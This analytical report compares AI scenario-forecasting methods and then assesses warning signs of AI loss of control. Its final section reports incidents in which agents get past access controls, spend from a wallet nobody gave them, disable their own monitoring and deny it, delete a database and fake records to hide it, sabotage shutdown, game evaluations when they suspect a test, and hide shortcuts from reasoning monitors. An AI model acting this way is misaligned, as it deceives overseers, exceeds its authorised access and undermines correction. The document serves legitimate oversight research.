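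A striking success is still some evidence of skill, but how much depends on how often other scenarios failed. Suppose a skilled author produces an impressive scenario half the time and an unskilled one 5% of the time. If one author in ten is skilled, an impressive scenario raises the chance that its author is skilled to 53%. If one in a hundred is, the chance rises to 9%. Grading the forgotten scenarios would help show which case is closer to the truth. *AI 2027* is better evidence in this respect because it was famous before anyone could know how accurate it would be.

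Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) includes a chapter on life in 2019, when keyboards are rare, people see virtual worlds through glasses and contact lenses, and nearly all roads have automated driving systems. In 2020 the researcher Stuart Armstrong published volunteers' grades for about a hundred of the chapter's predictions. The volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false. Kurzweil mostly expected changes too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists newer forecasts with the same error, including one by Elon Musk.

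Forecasts that underestimated AI progress are easier to find among numerical predictions than among written scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which forecasters expected the best AI to score 12.7% on competition maths problems by June 2022, but it scored about 50%. A scenario in which little happens gives its writer less to narrate and will probably attract fewer readers, so scenarios that underestimated progress may be the most likely to be forgotten.

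### What a fair test would need

In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce a story from the same year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That is a fair demand of any one critic, but testing scenario writing as a forecasting method would require many authors to register scenarios on the same day, including some in which AI progress is slow and uneventful, and a commitment to grade them all.

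Someone other than the scenario authors should then write one list of questions about capabilities, companies, politics and harm, and every scenario author should answer all of them. The answers should include ranges as well as single figures. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of, and many answered so narrowly that, on one question, no outcome could have fallen within more than half of the ranges. A panel of experts and superforecasters should answer the same list without reading the scenarios.

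The test also needs a trend line as a control. Before the start, the organisers should fix which data it uses, how many years it covers and how to extend it, or they could choose a flattering version later. They could then score each scenario as

skill = 1 − (scenario's average error ÷ trend line's average error)

If the trend line misses benchmark scores by 20 points on average and a scenario misses them by 15, the scenario's skill is 0.25. A skill of zero means the scenario was no more accurate than the trend line, and a negative skill means it was less accurate. The organisers should calculate skill separately for each kind of question, because good forecasts about benchmarks could otherwise hide bad ones about governments. They should also group questions that share a cause, such as five tests of coding, so that one lucky guess about coding doesn't decide the result.

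## Trials that break scenarios into forecast questions

Grading a scenario requires waiting until its dates have passed, which can take years. Officials would like to know much sooner which of several scenarios is emerging. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find out by dividing scenarios into questions that forecasters can answer within months.

### Clusters of short-term questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed keeping several contrasting scenarios and writing a cluster of short-term questions for each. Their example used four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For "Triumphant China", they asked whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. They also asked when its international television network would overtake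 Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa. None of the answers could settle what China will be like in 2050, but if the forecasts for the whole cluster moved the same way, American officials would have a reason to reconsider their strategy.

Someone who could see the future must be able to answer every question without asking what it means. Scoblic and Tetlock call this the clairvoyance test. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague to pass, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" does.

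The main advantage of forecasts over a military indicator list is that they can change before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take Taiwan from 10% to 20%, the US Navy has learned something useful while Taiwan still controls the island. A varied cluster of questions also makes analysts less likely to put too much weight on a single sign.

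However, Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when they look three to five years ahead. The questions therefore have to be about the near future, and someone still has to judge what the answers imply about 2050. Some questions are also more informative than others. Growth above 10% was improbable even for a China on its way to triumph, so a question about it was almost certain to be answered "no", which would hardly change anyone's mind.

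### The Foretell trial

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of this idea on a public website called Foretell. By October 2020, about 1,000 people had registered as forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields.

The trial started from two uncertainties: how tense relations between the United States and China would be, and how well the AI industry would do. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) combines them into three scenarios. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the world economy fails to recover from the pandemic, and AI research comes to depend on defence money. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease while the AI industry booms and hires remote workers worldwide. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the industry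 booms, which brings technology companies into conflict with the Defense Department. CSET left out the fourth combination, less tension and a declining AI industry, after experts said it was unlikely.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, then divided each scenario into predictors, which are trends that should come before it, and chose measurable quantities for each predictor. They showed the forecasters the past values of each quantity and asked for future ones. A standard statistical method also projected the past values forward, with a 95% confidence interval showing the range of values that past variation would lead one to expect. The gap between the forecast and the projection is the trend departure, which they scaled like this:

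trend departure = (forecast or actual value − projected value) ÷ size of the projection's 95% confidence interval

Trade between the two countries in 2019 was $109 billion below the projection. The interval was $71 billion, so the departure was 109 ÷ 71, or 1.5, toward less trade. The forecasters expected trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, but the unusual result for 2019 had widened the interval to $156 billion, so the departure was only 0.9.

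Four measures tracked rising tension, and a positive score meant that a measure was moving towards more tension. Falling trade scored 0.9, fewer visas for highly skilled Chinese workers 1.1, worsening American opinion of China 0.5, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace 0. The average is about 0.6. If an analyst instead gives trade 50% of the weight, visas and opinion 20% each, and flights 10%, the score becomes 0.45 + 0.22 + 0.10 + 0, or about 0.8.

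The table shows the score for each predictor and the direction in which each scenario needed it to move.

| Predictor | Forecast departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | 0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defense Department spending on AI research | 0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
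| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not used |
| Remote technology work | 5.2 | Flat or down | Up | Not used |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely, and that Tense Economic-Security Balance was slightly ahead because of commercial investment. They declined to calculate an overall score for each scenario because they had too few measures and because averaging a second time would magnify any errors in choosing and weighting them.

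This was wise, because a simple average of the predictors, with signs reversed where a scenario predicted a fall, would have put Virtually Integrated first with 0.9, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance with 0.3. Without the remote work predictor, Virtually Integrated would have scored −0.2. The pandemic had sent programmers home regardless of relations between the US and China, so the increase in remote work was a poor guide to which scenario was emerging. A trend departure measures only how surprising a value is, and even a very surprising value can have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

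### How accurate the forecasts were

CSET later checked the forecasts for the first 16 questions whose outcomes were known. The forecasters' average error was 0.28 on the trend departure scale, compared with 0.54 for the projections. The forecasters were more accurate than the projections on nine questions, less accurate on two and about as accurate on the other five. They overestimated the fall in trade in 2020, but their average forecast of $510 billion was closer to the actual figure of $560 billion than the projection of $635 billion.

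If the two methods were equally good and the questions were independent, the forecasters would win at least nine of the 11 decided questions only about 3% of the time. But the questions weren't independent, because the pandemic affected many of them. About a third of the forecasters' total advantage came from the single question about remote jobs for software engineers. Everyone answering it knew that offices had closed, but the statistical method didn't use that information. The result is therefore good evidence that people can improve on a trend line when they know about a recent shock, but weaker evidence that they can foresee one.

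Some forecasters may also have seen part of the data, because several questions stayed open during the period they covered. CSET checked earlier forecasts for the questions where this seemed most likely and found no important difference. The forecasters expected funding for facial recognition companies and negative press coverage of the technology to stay on trend, but both fell well below it.

### Which scenario 2025 resembled

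By 2025 the world looked most like the Tense Economic-Security Balance scenario. The Government Office for Science reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and that outside funding for AI companies grew by over 200% in 2025. It also describes a world in which export controls had become important policy tools and the United States and China each led a sphere of influence.

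The match is good on the two main uncertainties and worse on the details. Aiken and Page expected the boom to come from public interest in things like driverless cars and health screening after the pandemic. It came mostly from chatbots and the models behind them. They also expected technology companies to resist security restrictions more and more boldly, but by 2025 several AI companies had signed contracts with the American military.

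The trial deserves only modest credit for favouring this scenario. Tensions were already rising in 2020, and they rose in two of the three scenarios, so the hard part was predicting whether the AI industry would boom. The forecast departure on that predictor was only 0.2, and in a later analysis CSET treated anything below 0.3 as no departure. The first outcomes were slightly worse than the forecasts. Funding for private technology companies had a departure of −0.3, job postings in machine learning −0.2, and the revenue of the largest companies −0.1. By the trial's rule, those figures pointed slightly towards Domestic & Securitized, the scenario in which commercial AI investment falls.

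Part of the problem is that measuring departures from a trend can't reveal a boom that is already part of the trend. The largest companies' revenue was almost exactly what past growth implied, but that growth had been fast. Predicting whether an industry will boom therefore requires looking at its growth rate as well as its departure from trend. Even that might not have helped in 2020, because the measures covered only a few months and ChatGPT was still two years away. Short-term questions can reveal a change that has already begun, but they need updating to catch later changes.

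Page and colleagues intended the system to run continuously and suggested it could help officials who disagree about the future. For example, two officials might disagree about whether the Domestic & Securitized scenario will happen but agree on what to do if it does. They could then use dozens of regularly updated measures to decide when to reopen the question. However, forecasters who want a particular policy might submit dishonest forecasts to get it.

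### Choosing questions by the value of their answers

Foretell's designers chose their questions largely by judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, later tried to measure how useful each question was. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of AI-caused human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. The interviewers then asked for events that would change this estimate considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases conditional on an earlier event.

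The team turned the answers into 75 forecast questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or didn't happen. The team used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects to change their mind on learning the answer.

How much a forecaster can expect to learn from asking about an event depends partly on how likely the event is. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 2% chance, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that estimate to 8%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate should fall to about 1.3%, so that the probability-weighted average stays at 2%. The expected change is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.67, or 1.2 percentage points. A second event would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening, so its expected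 change is about 0.1 points. By this measure, the forecaster can expect to learn about 12 times as much by asking about the first event, even though the second would be far more alarming.

The team compared 13 of the questions from its interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For questions due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The interviews also produced more questions about alignment and concrete harm, while the websites had more about the speed of AI progress.

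The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The second-highest, at 3.6%, was about AI systems taking away people's rights by 2030. It lists several ways this could happen, such as AI systems in one country keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions, about success in aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

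By these scores, the most informative events are already disasters, and by the time one happens there may be little left to warn about. The third-ranked question, about revenue from deep learning (the technique behind today's AI), scored only 1.7%, but anyone can check the answer every quarter. An organisation that wants to act early should probably accept some less informative questions that will be answered sooner, and watch how the forecasts for the more alarming ones change.

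The scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they will change their minds. People often revise their beliefs less than the evidence requires, so some of these questions may be less useful than they seem. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first answers arrive in 2030. The exact ranking is unreliable because it is based on eight forecasters' quick judgments about very low probabilities. The study also had no sceptical experts or worried superforecasters, so it couldn't show whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their expertise or because of their views on the risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put ten of the questions to the public in August 2024, in a series that runs until 2100.

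### The RAND and Metaculus method

Foretell changed hands twice and ended up at RAND. *Issue Decomposition* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2022) describes the procedure that Foretell's successor used. The procedure divides a strategic issue into drivers, which directly influence it, and then into signals, which are events or measurements that reveal how a driver is changing. Staff write forecast questions about the signals. They then combine the forecasts into a dashboard, report or index for decision-makers, with advice from managers and subject experts on how the pieces interact.

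In 2026 RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus added scenarios and the value of information to this procedure. They call the result integrated strategic forecasting, and it has five steps:

1. Agree with the people who will use the work on its topic, purpose and timetable.
2. Write scenarios, divide them into drivers and signals, and turn the signals into questions, keeping those with the highest value of information.
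3. Arrange the questions on a map that shows which driver each one belongs to.
4. Feed the forecasts and the reasons for them back into the scenarios, and reconsider the scenarios when an answer contradicts one of their assumptions.
5. Brief decision-makers in time for their normal planning cycle, then repeat the process.

The fourth step, reintegrating the answers into the scenarios, is the hardest and the least tested. CSET tested whether forecasters could beat a projection, and McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce questions that forecasters consider informative. Neither trial tested whether this step helps anyone recognise the right scenario sooner or make a better decision. RAND and Metaculus present the method as exploratory.

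The forecasting programme has since closed. RAND keeps an archive of it, with 409 published questions, 298 of them scored, and 3,433 forecasters. Researchers could still use the archive for a partial test by sorting the questions according to the scenarios they were meant to separate and checking whether the forecasts moved towards the scenario that happened.

### The British government's scenarios for 2030

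The British government has written two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, and neither includes forecast questions. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so the selection doesn't indicate which scenarios are likely.

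The June 2026 set has six uncertainties because the office separated job losses from AI use. It scores each from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
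| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI and that everyone can afford it. A 5 for security means that AI systems do what their operators intend and that people misuse them less. The ends of each scale mark the range the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use.

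The scores summarise the stories well, but they would be hard to monitor. The office defines only the two ends of each scale, so two observers could easily disagree about whether the world has reached a 2 or a 3. The office itself scores distribution in Slow Burn as a 3 in the story and a 2 in the list of changes since the first set.

The office left likelihoods out of its remit, arguing that more data or probability calculations cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That may be a good reason not to assign the Take-Off scenario a 20% probability, but it is a weaker reason not to assign one to a well-defined event in 2027. Foretell's forecasters gave useful figures for several such events without anyone first agreeing on the probability of a whole scenario.

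The scenarios also assume that the British government makes no policy response, so that departments can test policies against them. Once ministers act, events in Britain can no longer be compared directly with the scenarios. If unemployment stays low, for example, that could be because AI is less disruptive than in Transformation Economy or because a retraining programme succeeded. An observer should therefore rely mostly on worldwide measures that British policy hardly affects, such as the capabilities of the best models.

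### Questions that could separate the scenarios early

AI capabilities won't distinguish the five scenarios for some time. Progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the decisive systems in Transformation Economy and Take-Off don't exist until 2029. Anyone who waited for capabilities to diverge would have about a year left before 2030. Economic and climate scenarios pose the same problem.

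The office groups the scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates compared with the current trend. This is close to a trend departure, but the office's evidence contains two very different trends. In the first, the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months. The second comes from METR, which found that this length, at a 50% success rate, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, implying a doubling about every three months. By the end of 2028, the first trend leads to tasks that take a person about two months, and the second to tasks that take more than ten years. An AI that could then do six months' work would be far ahead of the first trend but far behind the second. The office would need to choose a trend now to be able to judge later whether progress had slowed or accelerated.

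Other parts of the stories diverge sooner. The office advises departments to ask which measurements would show which future they were moving towards, but leaves them to choose the measurements. The questions below show how a cluster might begin. The thresholds are examples, and each question would need a named index or list of companies to pass the clairvoyance test.

| Question for the end of 2028 | Scenarios that "yes" would favour |
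|---|---|
| Has the combined market value of ten named AI companies fallen by at least a third during the year? | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Is the best open model at least 12 months behind the best closed one? | Transformation Economy, Take-Off |
| Have the European Union, Britain and the United States adopted a common safety standard for the most capable models? | Augmented Growth |
| Does the American government formally control who may use the newest models? | Take-Off |

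Forecasters could start answering these questions now, and the government could track how their answers change. The second question looks especially useful because the gap between open and closed models, which the office puts at about three months, grows to around 18 months in Transformation Economy but narrows in Open Frontier. A steady move in either direction during 2027 would be evidence of which scenario is unfolding, well before the scenarios differ in capability. The first question would be less useful for distinguishing Slow Burn from Open Frontier, since AI companies lose value in both.

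### Low-capability scenarios and the mathematics of 2026

The scenario with the least capable AI in the first set, "AI Disappoints", was soon out of date. In it, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually need close supervision. By June 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing existing systems that worked with high autonomy and outperformed experts in some fields. It replaced the scenario with "Slow Burn", in which AI writes nearly all code by 2030 but is still weak at producing novel insights. AI has the same weakness in the "Open Frontier" scenario.

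AI results in mathematics tested that limit within months. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof implies two other central conjectures in the same field, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

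Computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI on mathematics than on strategy or experimental science, so a defender of the two scenarios could argue that mathematics is a special case. The office does let its low-capability systems outperform experts in fields where answers are easy to check, but its examples are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It adds mathematics only for the systems in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. More importantly, a computer that can check a proof doesn't supply the idea for it. Counterexamples may need less insight, but djbinder found that they made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade.

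The claim that AI in 2030 will be weak at novel insight is therefore already wrong for mathematics. AI could still have the other weaknesses in the two scenarios in 2030, such as difficulty with open-ended tasks, negotiating and retaining skills learned on the job, and a proof is poor evidence about any of them. The results are also weak evidence about whether progress will slow after 2028. A shortage of chips could cause a slowdown even if the models of 2026 are very good at mathematics, but the slowdown would start from a higher level of ability than the office described.

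The office could keep both slowdowns and rewrite the capabilities that go with them. It could also replace the sentence about novel insight with a question about a field where answers are harder to check. For example, it could ask whether independent laboratories will confirm, by the end of 2028, at least five important findings in biology or materials science that began with a hypothesis proposed by AI. A panel named in advance would have to decide which findings are important and whether a person had suggested the hypothesis first. That would take far more judgment than checking a proof, but the answer would better show whether the limit in Slow Burn and Open Frontier exists outside mathematics.

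## Warning signs in deployed AI systems and the response to them

During 2026, AI agents got past access controls, spent money nobody had given them and weakened the software that monitored them. Scenario writers had imagined such behaviour for years. The incidents did little damage, so they are a fairly safe test of whether people recognise a warning sign, see it in time and act on it.

### A scale for loss of control

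In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, adapted the Cold War method of indications and warning to AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. The paper proposes seven indicators.

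| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow its operators' goals |
| Manipulation | Singles out and exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people |
| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or data beyond what it was given |
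| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but isn't the intended one |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its safe behaviour over repeated use |

They also propose a scale of warning levels, using systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels as models.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
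| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

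Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not formally assign a current level. Their evidence rules out the two lowest levels because they report that all seven indicators have appeared in real use as well as in research.

One case described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues fits two levels of their scale. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the data couldn't be restored. The researchers count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The presence of three indicators, the concealment and the harm all fit Level 4, but the researchers also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2. The description of Level 4 doesn't make clear whether meeting one criterion is enough, but if it is, the world had reached the second-highest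 level before the scale existed.

Some of the other examples count as goal misgeneralisation but would be just as likely in a world where AI posed no danger of escaping control, so their likelihood ratios must be close to 1. In one, researchers trained an agent in a simple computer game on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Another is a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code. An experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research is more informative. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials so that it could finish its task. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not end it for some models, so confusion about the instructions probably explains only part of it.

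### Placing the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by 16 October. In one that OpenAI rated "critical", a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model used a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not provided. Both models had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should go ahead. In a third case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

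A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

Anthropic reported similar behaviour on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. It had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal.

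| Incident | Indicators | Reason for a low level | Reason for a high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model takes hospital data | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Level 1: it was doing a research task | Level 3: other cases follow the same pattern |
| OpenAI model uses a stranger's wallet | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Level 1: it was in testing | Level 4: the owner may have lost money |
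| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | Deception, perhaps scheming | Level 2: there were two cases | Level 4: one agent concealed what it had done |
| Claude works around website restrictions | Unauthorised resource acquisition | Level 1: many cases arose in evaluations | Level 3: the pattern is consistent |
| Claude sends police a false tip | Deception | Level 2: it was one case with little effect | Level 4: if wasted police time counts as harm |

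Much of the disagreement arises because the scale separates research from real use, but several of these models were in training or testing when they acted on other people's websites. An observer who rates an incident by where the model was running could report "low", while one who rates it by where the effects occurred could report "high" or even "severe".

The scale also has no numbers for "isolated" or "widespread". If people gave AI agents a billion tasks a day and one in 100 million ended in such an incident, there would be ten incidents a day, which is widespread as a count but very rare as a rate. The scale doesn't specify how long the world must go without incidents before the level can fall.

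Level 3 probably describes late 2026 best overall. Two companies reported agents that worked around a block, and the cases involved several models and tasks. Some individual cases meet criteria for Level 4, but nothing on the list resembles Level 5.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. All these incidents would fall into their lowest category, "deviation", while the race ending of *AI 2027* would fall into the highest, "strict" loss of control. They warn that unclear definitions could lead people both to raise false alarms and to miss early signs. Their categories are clearer than IST's about present harm but give less warning, because they group an agent that lies about disabling its monitoring with one that merely botches a spreadsheet.

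### Whether observers can see the signs

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI notified the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

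In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 replaces Agent-2 after about two months. With a delay like Australia's, a government would learn what Agent-2 had done only after the company had started using a more capable system.

A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from June, and Forlini reports that it had discovered three of them only in August or September. Reporting deadlines don't solve this problem. The European Union's code of practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but both periods begin only when the company becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code also has no clear place for misaligned behaviour that causes no breach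 and no measurable harm, such as AI agents filling a disused wiki with posts. Such cases could be the most useful for early warning, because they come before the damage.

The number of known incidents also depends on how much each company tests and publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published assessments of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so these counts don't show whose models behave worse. The list includes a warning that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

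After hacking exercises that summer led to real security incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent evaluations for models that had broken out of their closed test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company found none that had broken through to forbidden outside resources, though models had exploited mistakes in how staff had set up the environments. The October report then described unintended actions on live websites. Both findings can be true, because a search for escapes can miss misbehaviour by a model that is allowed to use the internet.

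Outside reviewers can see evidence that the public can't, but it may not reassure them. On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. That reason will weaken as models improve, and METR estimated the same month that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training, and it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

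Many models now suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated.

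A good test result can be almost uninformative if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. If a safe model passes a test 99% of the time and a misaligned model that doesn't suspect a test passes 60% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 6%. If the misaligned model suspects a test 96% of the time, and then passes as often as a safe model would, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.9%. This is a worst case, because a model may mention the possibility of a test and behave no differently. When Anthropic, in its assessment of the summer incidents, altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm but still took offensive actions.

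An accident at Google shows how training can make a warning sign less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have reported a large improvement while missing a larger share of the shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

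Developers can protect against this by keeping at least one measure that they never use in training. For example, they could compare what a model did to a set of files with what appears in its reasoning. A widening gap would be a warning sign.

### What company thresholds require

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which risks they will measure and how they will respond. Under a well-designed framework, once a model reaches a certain level of risk, the company must either show that its safeguards have reached a matching level or pause. For example, once a model can carry out a month of AI research unaided, the company might have to show that its monitors catch 99% of planted attempts at sabotage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and harmful manipulation.

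Existing frameworks are much vaguer than that example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to an unrealistic standard.

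These frameworks have serious weaknesses as tools for warning. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds depended on vague words such as "severe". Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and did not make clear who could decide. For loss of control, most described open research questions instead of safeguards. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks.

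Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document promises. Frameworks can also change. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, replacing earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. California's law may discourage precise commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and it is much easier to prove that a developer crossed an exact threshold than that it broke a promise to consider something.

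### From a warning to a decision

OpenAI acted on a warning in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a reporter that the company had paused one training run for two weeks and was holding back a larger one until new safeguards were ready. His comments, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, include "I think it is a good time to slow down."

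This counts against one part of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain ignores its safety team's memos. OpenAI acted despite strong competition and with no law forcing it to. But its sacrifice was modest, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about seven weeks later, whereas the company in the story has to give up the system doing most of its research. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the successor had lost the bad behaviour or had only become better at hiding it, as Google's model did with its shortcuts.

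Governments seem less prepared than the companies. IST ran two tabletop exercises, in which people act out their response to an invented crisis, with elements of a loss-of-control incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of such an incident. Members of IST's working group had already suspected that companies and researchers were concentrating on technical details while policymakers lacked awareness of the problem. Their suspicion is plausible, but two exercises that the organisers ran to test it are weak evidence. IST's scale would be of little help to officials who first hear of loss of control during a crisis, and IST has left the measures for each level to later publications.

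### Imagined fire alarms

In the early 2020s, people worried about AI discussed "fire alarms", events so striking that everyone would agree it was time to act. One list included leading researchers voicing alarm, investors putting billions into brand-new AI companies, one company spending about $100 billion on computing in a year, and military leaders becoming convinced that an effort like the Manhattan Project could produce human-level AI within five to ten years. It also included destructive computer worms and openly malicious AI assistants.

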